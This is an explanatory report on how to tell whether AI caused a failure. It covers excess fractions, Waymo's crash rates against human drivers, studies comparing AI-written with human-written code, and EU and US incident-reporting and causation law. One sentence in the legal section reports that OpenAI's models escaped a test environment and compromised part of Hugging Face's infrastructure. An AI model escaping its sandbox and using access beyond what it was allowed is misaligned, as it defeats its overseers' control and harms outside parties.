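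### The excess fraction

The risk ratio (RR) gives a simple estimate of how many failures AI added:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

With a risk ratio of 1.5, the excess fraction is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. The result depends on the baseline. In the first table, the same assistant has an excess fraction of one third against an average developer and two thirds against an expert. The fraction is negative against the same developer working alone, because the assistant prevented more failures than it added.

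The excess fraction of one third is the probability that AI caused any given failure if two assumptions hold, as Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation*. They call this the probability of necessity, which for code is the chance that a failed AI-assisted change would have worked without AI. The first assumption is no confounding, meaning that the changes made with AI would have failed as often as the others if people had made them by hand. The second is that AI never prevents a failure that a person would have caused.

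#### When AI prevents failures too

The assumption that AI never prevents a failure is hard to believe for code. An assistant that leaves out a check for missing postcodes may still include one for negative prices, which a tired developer would have left out. If AI prevents some failures, the excess fraction is a lower limit on the probability of necessity. The upper limit is one, unless failures are so common that the two failure rates add up to more than one. The earlier example, with ten failures in 1,000 changes by hand and 15 in 1,000 with an assistant, therefore gave a range from one third to one. Tian and Pearl prove that such data cannot give tighter limits.

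A risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above one half, which matters to courts that ask whether causation is more likely than not. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* points out that the probability can still be above one half when the ratio is below 2.

The true value depends on whether AI and people fail on the same changes. If both fail on the same difficult ones, the probability is one third. If their mistakes are unrelated, a developer working alone would have failed on only about 1% of the changes the assistant got wrong, so the probability is about 99%. A company could learn which is closer to the truth by asking developers who haven't seen the faults to redo some of the failed changes without AI.

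#### When developers choose what to give the AI

Developers choose which changes to make with an AI assistant, which confounds comparisons with unassisted work. If they keep the riskiest changes for themselves, AI-assisted changes may fail less often even if the assistant makes each change riskier. Santoro makes a similar point about hospitals, where even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes can't show that AI caused them without a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

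Tian and Pearl illustrate the problem with invented figures for a drug:

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

Together, the trial and the figures for 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug show that it killed both of the users who died. According to the trial, 1.4% of patients die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. But 28 died among those who avoided it, which leaves no expected deaths among those who took it. On its own, the trial gives a risk ratio of 1.14 and an excess fraction of 12.5%, so the drug seems unlikely to have killed any particular patient. The figures for patients who chose make it look as if the drug saves lives, because the sickest patients avoided it.

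This argument does not account for chance, and it depends on the patients in the trial being similar to the others. A software company could collect the same kind of evidence by randomly assigning some changes to be made with or without AI and recording whether developers choose to use AI for the rest.

#### When AI brings a failure forward

The excess fraction can be much smaller than the share of harms an exposure contributed to, even when the exposure never prevents a harm. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives a hypothetical example of a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia. Without the radiation, 18 would have developed it in that time, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

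If the radiation gave six people leukaemia and had no effect on the others, it contributed to a quarter of the cases. But if it brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, and only the six that would have appeared after the 20-year mark count as extra. The totals are the same either way, so a larger study wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* restates the distinction as whether the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, or for it to occur at all.

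Coding assistants can make failures happen sooner by speeding up the work. If a team finishes a year's planned changes by June, some faults that would have surfaced in the autumn will surface in the spring. These faults will look like extra ones if we count only to June, but counting to December may show no excess. If the shop's page crashed in April instead of October, the importance of the assistant's effect depends on how much the date mattered to the shop.

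An excess fraction measured on one team also can't be assumed to hold for another. Greenland and Robins point to a gene that can cause severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of a certain amino acid, so its effect depends on what a population eats. Similarly, an assistant's faults reach customers only where tests and reviewers miss them.

### How driverless cars compare with people

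Driving has probably the most developed human baseline of any work that AI now does. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, compares its cars with people driving in the same places. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human-driven vehicles per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
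| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The rate ratio is the risk ratio calculated per mile. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline predicts, regardless of who was at fault. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the main question is whether the human figures are a fair comparison.

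People don't report every crash, but US regulators require companies like Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The estimate comes without a margin of error and may not suit every city, but even without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

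The human baseline excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Location matters even more, since the human baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. A national average would be a poor comparison for either city. Within each city, Waymo also weights the baseline toward the areas where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used the same approach.

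The comparison also depends on the unit, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers. Abraham and colleagues found 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles in the AI Incident Database, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But they caution that their incidents include near misses and come from several places, while their mileage covers only California.

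#### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed the driverless crashes that people wouldn't normally report, instead of raising the human figures to account for unreported crashes. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, or might have, in only 22% of them.

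IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes, after exclusions, in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The result depends on the filtering. Fewer than one in five of Waymo's driverless crashes passed the filter, so counting all of them would have given a rate of roughly seven per million miles, well above the human figure. The judgements were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. Some filtering was also necessary, because comparing every scrape Waymo reports with only the crashes that people report to the police would be misleading.

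In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies cover different years and outcomes, and they also use different baselines. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where it drives. If those places are busier than average, that weighting raises the human crash rate and explains part of the gap between the two San Francisco results.

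### Criticisms of the driving comparison

One objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is not very impressive. Waymo replies that these drivers are on the road now, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. This reply is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, but weaker for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human taxi driver. Waymo says public data on taxis are too limited for a comparison with taxi drivers.

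Self-driving cars can be compared with only the newest human-driven cars, a stricter baseline than all human-driven cars because new cars often have modern safety technology. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

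Waymo's cars also drive some miles empty, with no passenger who could be hurt. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on having a passenger, fell by a similar amount. This is a good answer about injuries, but empty miles also enlarge the denominator of the crash rate. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 64% below the human rate per mile, rather than 82%. Taxi drivers cover empty miles too, but people driving their own cars mostly don't.

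#### Could safer cars still cause more crashes?

A Waymo mile has 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human mile, so the service increases the total number of crashes if fewer than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace human driving. Waymo argues that the total could rise only if its service increased overall driving by more than 80%. That threshold is wrong, because even a small fleet would add crashes if none of its miles replaced human driving.

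Far more than 18 in 100 probably do, so Waymo has very likely reduced the total. But its figure of 841 fewer injury crashes is a comparison with average human drivers covering the same distance. Without Waymo, some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so Waymo has probably prevented fewer than 841.

#### What an average can hide

Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* quotes the law professor Matthew Wansley, who warns that autonomous vehicles will make errors that human drivers would not. Waymo's figures already include any crashes these errors cause, so the errors don't undermine the average. But they do matter when someone asks what caused a particular crash. Teoh and colleagues mention a driverless car from another company, Cruise, that dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had knocked into its path. An excellent safety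 record wouldn't show that a human driver would have done the same.

Waymo's rate ratio is below 1, so its excess fraction is negative and the lower limit on the probability of necessity is zero. The upper limit is still 100%, so Waymo's software could still have caused a particular crash. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who says that a company testing a cancer drug can't avoid regulation by arguing that some patients would have died of cancer anyway. The same is true of driverless cars, since a good average safety record doesn't settle what a company owes the people its cars injure.

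Crash rates also miss some harms. Yarin and Anand (2026) point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle contributed to them, because police data don't count such vehicles either. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

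When companies don't publish their mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this and acknowledges that the method gives no information about rates. The mix can be misleading. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and one in six in the human baseline, but Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of them per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the human rate. Similarly, if a type of vulnerability makes up a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code than in human-written code, AI may still introduce it less often than people do.

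### What driving has that coding lacks

Three kinds of record make the driving comparison possible:

| Record | Driving | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who was operating | Crash reports indicate whether automation was engaged and whether a human driver was present | AI signatures are often missing and rarely identify individual lines |
| Exposure | Miles driven | No agreed unit; lines, changes and deployments can give different answers |
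| Incidents | US regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021 | No general duty to report ordinary software failures |

Even the data on driving has gaps, because no national rule in the United States requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its own voluntarily. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police, but nobody can tell whether that was a lot without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove. Regulators also raised the threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date wouldn't by itself mean the cars had become safer.

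A software company could keep similar records by logging which lines AI wrote, how many changes of each kind the team made, and which changes failed. It would also need developers who still work without AI. People drove about 222 billion miles in the places and years that IIHS studied, but a company where every developer uses an assistant may soon have no comparison group.

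## Does AI-assisted code fail more often than human-written code?

When people and models write code for the same task, the models tested so far have usually produced more security flaws. Among changes that reviewers have accepted, AI-written changes seem to introduce bugs about as often as human-written ones, or slightly less often. Almost all of this evidence concerns flaws in code, not outages, leaks or losses.

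### Why "45% failed" is half a comparison

In 2025, the security company Veracode reported that 45% of the AI-written samples in its tests contained a security flaw. To learn how many of those failures exceed the human baseline, we would need to know how often people fail the same tasks under the same checks. If people failed 30% of them, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the excess fraction one third. If people failed 45%, AI would have added no failures, and if they failed 60%, AI would have failed less often than people.

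A vulnerability rate for AI code can look very different beside a measured human rate. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, FormAI, which used a model checker to label 51.2% of programs written by GPT-3.5 as vulnerable. A model checker searches systematically for inputs that would make a program misbehave. Mahmud and colleagues ran the same checker, with different settings, on C++ programs written by models and by people. Among the programs on which it reached a verdict, it flagged 56.9% of the AI ones and 60.1% of the human ones.

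A human baseline is useful only if the human samples are selected fairly. Mahmud and colleagues also mention a study by Asare and colleagues, who had GitHub Copilot write code at places in real projects where people had introduced a vulnerability. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as people, but the sample included only places where people had failed, so Copilot could not have done worse.

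### People and models given the same job

The largest comparisons pair each human-written function with AI versions of it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) uses 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public GitHub projects, each with a docstring, a short note describing what the function does. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, from April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote their own versions from the docstrings. The researchers then scanned all the code with Semgrep, which looks for risky patterns without running the code.

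| Author | Python functions flagged | Risk ratio | Java functions flagged | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | – | 3.0% | – |
| ChatGPT | 8.0% | 1.4 | 8.2% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 1.4 | 19.6% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 1.03 | 6.1% | 2.0 |

Every model did worse than people, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to more than sixfold, so a single figure for "AI code" would be misleading. Function length doesn't explain the gap, because the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, and counting problems per line makes the models look worse. In Python, Semgrep reported about 7 problems per 1,000 lines of human code and between 20 and 27 per 1,000 lines of AI code.

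The types of flaw also differed. Semgrep found 13,419 places in ChatGPT's Python where an attacker might run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. People more often failed to check for unusual conditions (13,157 cases, compared with 1,539 for ChatGPT). In DeepSeek's Java, more than 60% of the findings were for sensitive information written to log files or debugging code left switched on. These flaws are often less serious, but even without them DeepSeek's code had almost five times as many findings as the human code.

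Unlike for security flaws, the tools here check for ordinary defects, and the results are mixed. They flagged 55% of the human-written Python functions and only 39% of ChatGPT's. But nearly half of the warnings about human code were for using parts of a program that are private by convention, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. The most common warning about Qwen's code was for unused function inputs. Neither problem would normally crash a program, so these counts are weak evidence about failures.

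The same team later added 280,518 functions in C. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reports that model-written code again had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but that human-written code had more high-severity memory findings in C. C programmers manage memory by hand, and the human functions were about twice as long, so those functions probably had more places where a memory mistake could occur.

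#### Finished code against first drafts

Improta and colleagues argue that, because each pair of functions does the same job, any difference is due to who wrote them. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from the pairing alone.

The pairing controls for the task, but the two versions were at different stages of development. The human functions came from popular projects, where colleagues may have reviewed them and users may have reported bugs in them. Each model had one attempt, with no tests, no review and no access to the rest of the project.

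Missing context can also change which function contains a risky line. A person's function might run a command by calling a helper elsewhere in the project. A model that can't see the helper has to write that code itself. Semgrep may then flag the model's function but not the person's, even if the helper has the same flaw. The many warnings about code marked private suggest that the human functions relied heavily on the code around them. The gap between AI and human code may therefore be smaller for whole programs than for single functions.

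One bias has the opposite effect and lowers DeepSeek's measured flaw rate. DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,071 of the Java tasks, and an empty answer can't contain a flaw. Excluding those answers raises the rate from 19.6% to 21.4%.

These studies are good evidence about what happens if someone pastes a model's first answer into a project unchecked, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a team tests and reviews the code its assistant writes.

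### When different checks give opposite answers

Mahmud and colleagues went further by running the code. They used 851 programming-contest problems, for which three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder) wrote 7,223 programs. The human baseline was 1,695 solutions that the contests had accepted. The answer depended on the check:

| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
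|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck (reads the code) | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Clang-Tidy (reads the code) | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers (watch the program run) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checker (searches possible inputs) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Sanitizers report illegal memory access or arithmetic as it happens, so they come closest to detecting a real failure. They flagged AI programs 3.6 times as often as human ones, partly because the AI programs failed more tests. After adjustment for test failures and for the similarity between solutions to the same problem, the estimated odds of a violation were 2.15 times as high for AI code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

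The model checker's opposite result is weaker evidence because the checker covers inputs that the contest rules exclude. For instance, one program failed only if the number of items was about minus two billion. The checker also gave a conclusive result for 59% of the human programs but for fewer than 40% of each model's. Such inputs matter more on a public website, though, where an attacker can choose what to send.

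The human programs had also passed a filter that the AI programs had not, since the contests had already accepted them. The researchers' figures make it possible to separate programs that passed every test from those that didn't:

| Sanitizer violations | AI programs | Human programs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 1.8% (14 of 764) | 3.6% (27 of 748) |
| Did not pass every test | 18.7% (600 of 3,203) | 6.5% (16 of 247) |

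Almost all of the AI violations were in programs that failed the tests, which a developer would have had reason to fix or discard. Among programs that passed, the human ones had twice the violation rate of the AI ones, so the result depends heavily on whether we count everything a model writes or only the code that passes. This doesn't show that tested AI code is safer, because only 19% of the AI programs passed, compared with 75% of the human ones, and the AI programs that passed may have been for easier problems.

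### Accepted changes in public projects

Repository studies count only changes that developers kept. Khosravani and Mockus compared commits by three AI agents with human commits in the same projects. One of their measures is the revert rate, the share of commits that somebody later undid. Another is the adjacency ratio, which is the share of human bug-fix commits where the previous commit to the same file was the agent's, divided by the agent's share of all commits in the project.

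| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Adjacency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The revert rates are not consistently higher for either AI-assisted or human-written code. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a higher rate because people often use it in new projects, where they experiment more. But the human commits came from the same projects, so this explains the higher rate only if the agent did more of the experimenting. A low rate is also hard to interpret. Developers can delete an assistant's commit they dislike before sharing it, so neither the commit nor a revert appears in the public history. They may also fix a faulty change instead of reverting it.

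All three adjacency ratios are below 1, meaning that bug fixes follow AI commits less often than the number of AI commits would predict. This could happen even if AI code were as buggy as human code, because people tend to return to files they have worked on before. Suppose an agent makes 30% of a project's commits, mostly in its own files, so that only 10% of human commits of any kind follow one of the agent's in the same file. If the agent's code is as buggy as everyone else's, the ratio will still be about 0.33, the figure for Claude Code. A better baseline would be how often human commits that don't fix bugs follow an AI commit.

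The measure also leaves out bugs that an agent fixed itself, and there could be many of these. About 55% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix words in their messages, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. Recent AI commits have also had less time to receive a fix than older human ones.

Khosravani and Mockus checked their method against the line-by-line tracing used in SZZ, on 357 pairs of files and fixes. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether AI or a person made the earlier change. But line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of the cases to AI, so labeling every change human would have matched it just as often. The archive was also missing between 15% and 46% of recent commits, so the commit treated as the previous one was often not the real one. The researchers rightly call the adjacency ratios their weakest evidence on quality.

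#### Matching pull requests

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, matched by project and period, from Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They used the SZZ algorithm to find which ones had introduced a bug. The share that had was slightly lower for agents in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). With four tests, there is about an 8% chance of at least one result that strong by luck alone.

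The SZZ program used in the study makes many errors. In an earlier evaluation that the study cites, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of all the commits that had introduced one. Suppose that 10% of human pull requests and 15% of the agents' introduce a bug, a true risk ratio of 1.5. With similar error rates, the program would flag about 17% of the human pull requests and 20% of the agents', a ratio of only 1.16. A gap that small could easily go undetected in a single period, with fewer than 600 pull requests on each side. Since the agents' rate was lower in every period, a true ratio of 1.5 is unlikely, but the study can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

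Matching by project and period removes some important differences, but not differences in the task. Agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies (outside components) and tests, and changes to documentation rarely break anything. Reviewers also merged a smaller share of the agents' work (about 77%) than of people's (about 85%), so the comparison is more informative about the code that users receive than about what agents write before review. Most of the agents' merged pull requests in the wider dataset came from Codex, so the result may not hold for other tools.

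The agents' bug rate also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to use agents better, or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that newer changes had been in use for less time when data collection ended in November 2025, so people had found fewer of their bugs.

Other repository studies are less favourable to AI. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues studied about 110,000 pull requests and found that projects kept less of the agents' code than of human-written code, and rewrote more of it. The agents' code may have been faulty, or agents may work more often on parts of a project that are still changing.

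### What randomised trials have found

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, so skill and choice of task should be similar in both groups on average. The first security trials used models that are now very old. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, some of them with an assistant based on OpenAI's original Codex model. The students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others did, which the researchers considered a small effect.

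Perry and colleagues (2023) found a more worrying result in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 participants security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message. The 33 with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than the 14 without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. With only 14 people in the comparison group, one person's mistake changes its failure rate by seven percentage points. The two trials also used different tasks, so they don't really contradict each other. An assistant might do little harm in routine C programming and more harm when the user has to know which encryption method is safe.

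Later trials have mostly measured outcomes other than failure. In 2025, the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks by 16 experienced open-source developers. It found that AI made them 19% slower, but didn't measure how often the finished changes later failed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) had developers add a feature to a Java application with or without AI, then had other developers extend the results without AI. Among 151 participants, it found no significant overall difference in how easily the second group could work with the code. This is modest evidence against the view that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, but it doesn't show how often the code would fail in use.

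### What happens when teams adopt AI

Adoption studies follow projects or companies before and after they start using AI. They can capture effects that a short trial misses, such as tired reviewers or code that grows harder to understand. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adopters sped up for a short time, but their code had a lasting increase in complexity and in warnings from code checkers. The comparison group makes this more convincing than a before-and-after count. But as Khosravani and Mockus note, the study identified adopters by a configuration file, which is weak evidence of use, and projects may adopt Cursor just as they begin a burst of new work.

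Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after Claude Code arrived, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. The agent may have introduced more bugs, or developers may have used it to clear a backlog of old ones. There was no comparison group to help distinguish between these explanations.

The most direct evidence from inside a company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026). He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is better evidence about ordinary commercial work than results from contest problems or student exercises.

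But with twice as many changes, the same revert rate means twice as many reverted changes. The rate also leaves out faults that nobody noticed and any that developers fixed with a new pull request instead of a revert. More faults may have gone unnoticed if reviewers had less time for each change.

### Why the results differ, and how quickly they age

Much of the disagreement arises because studies examine code at different stages. Same-task studies examine what a model first writes, while repository studies examine the code people decided to keep. A model could write twice as many flaws as a person and still add few to the finished product if tests and reviewers catch most of them. Both results appear in Mahmud and colleagues' dataset of programs. How well a team tests and reviews its code may therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

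Labelling errors also bias the repository results towards no difference, because some of the code labelled as human is unmarked AI code. The same-task studies don't have this problem, since the researchers generated the AI code themselves and mostly used human code written before AI assistants were common.

The models in these studies also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 was already more than two years old when Cotroneo and colleagues published their results, and none of the same-task comparisons with people covers the strongest models of late 2026. Improta and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Code checkers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. But the tasks came from a set designed to be prone to such problems, so the figures don't show how often the model errs in ordinary work or whether it does better than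 GPT-3.5.

Newer models could raise or lower the failure rate of AI-assisted code relative to human-written code. They may make fewer mistakes in a single function, but developers may also give them larger jobs and check less of the result. A study of short functions would measure only the first effect.

### From flaws to harm

None of these studies measures harm directly. A Semgrep warning may concern code that no attacker can reach. A sanitizer violation is a real error, but it happened on a test input. A bug fix or a revert shows that somebody thought a change was wrong, perhaps before it affected anyone. If AI code had twice as many flaws, the number of incidents might rise by much more or much less, depending on which flaws reached users and what they exposed.

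Researchers count flaws partly because incidents are rare. Suppose that 1% of changes made by hand cause an outage, and 1.5% of those made with AI do. A randomised trial would need about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study with 47 participants would be too small to collect that many. A firm with 802 developers would need only about 19 changes from each, provided it recorded which changes used AI and which caused an outage.

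## What does the law require to be proved?

Regulators and courts can't wait for an experiment covering thousands of software changes, so they have to decide using whatever records exist. Reporting rules require little proof that a system caused harm, while courts that award compensation usually require proof that it more likely than not did. Regulators and courts can often decide these questions without finding out whether a model or a person wrote the faulty code.

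### Who has to report an incident?

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the system's provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days.

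A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. A human decision can come between the malfunction and the harm, for example when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

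This is a but-for test that compares what happened with what would have happened if the AI had worked correctly, rather than if there had been no AI. If the doctor, working alone, would have missed the same tumour, the AI made the patient no worse off than the human baseline. But the provider would apparently still have to report the harm, because a system that read the scan correctly would have prevented it. This test is easier to apply than a human baseline because nobody has to estimate how often doctors miss tumours.

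The draft also excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. Article 73 itself contains no such exception. The exclusion could let providers avoid reporting incidents by arguing, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the user was at fault.

It is not entirely clear when the duty starts. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice gave August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, it is hard to see which systems Article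 73 could cover, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but might not require reports of future incidents. Article 55 could also cover serious harm from code that such a model wrote for a customer, but the provider would first have to learn that its model had written the code.

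California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a few frontier AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the two laws as covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one where a model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Material contribution is a looser test than but-for causation, but the required scale of harm excludes almost every software failure.

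The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most relevant to ordinary code. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents, where these affect software and connected devices sold in the EU. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that stewards of open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

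| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Must the report say whether AI wrote the faulty code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | Not expressly, though it may be part of the explanation |
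| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | A similar, narrow set of incidents | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers and some open-source stewards | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | No |

If a coding assistant wrote a faulty line in a credit-scoring system, the provider would report the system's failure under Article 73 just as it would if a person had written the line. If the assistant wrote the same line in a payroll program that contains no AI, Article 73 wouldn't apply. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer could explain that its program lacked an access check without saying how that happened.

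These duties therefore won't produce a count of incidents caused by AI-written code. Even the reports about AI systems may not become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the AI Act's reports, which go to different authorities. One event can also produce several reports under different laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes a field in the Commission's draft form where providers can list the other reports, which would help authorities avoid counting an event twice.

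### The ordinary civil standard

In an English or American civil court, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant's wrongful act more likely than not caused the harm. The standard of proof is higher in some other countries. A German judge, for instance, generally has to be convinced that the claim is true.

The court compares what happened with what would have happened without the wrongful act, which need not be the use of AI. Suppose a contractor had built the online shop's payment page, and the shop sued because the contractor never tested it with a foreign address. The court would ask whether that test would have exposed the postcode fault. It could answer without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line.

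The human baseline matters if the shop argues instead that using an AI assistant for a payment page was itself careless. The shop would then have to show that the assistant wrote the line and that a developer working by hand would probably have got it right. This is much harder to prove, so a well-advised claimant would usually base its claim on the missing test.

### Does a doubled risk prove causation?

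Some American courts accept statistical evidence of causation when nobody can establish how a particular harm came about. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1995 case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. A risk ratio above 2 means an excess fraction above one half, which the court treated as meeting the "more likely than not" standard.

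Cotroneo and colleagues' risk ratios for ChatGPT's code, 2.7 in Java and 1.4 in Python, illustrate how this rule would work for software. If we treated the security warnings behind those ratios as harms, someone injured by the Java code would pass the test and someone injured by the Python code would fail it, although the same model wrote both.

The main objection to treating a ratio of 2 as a minimum is that courts would wrongly reject good claims. If an assistant also prevents some failures, or makes them happen sooner, it may more likely than not have caused a particular harm even when the ratio is below 2. The Ninth Circuit partly allowed for this problem by accepting that a lower ratio could be combined with other evidence about the individual.

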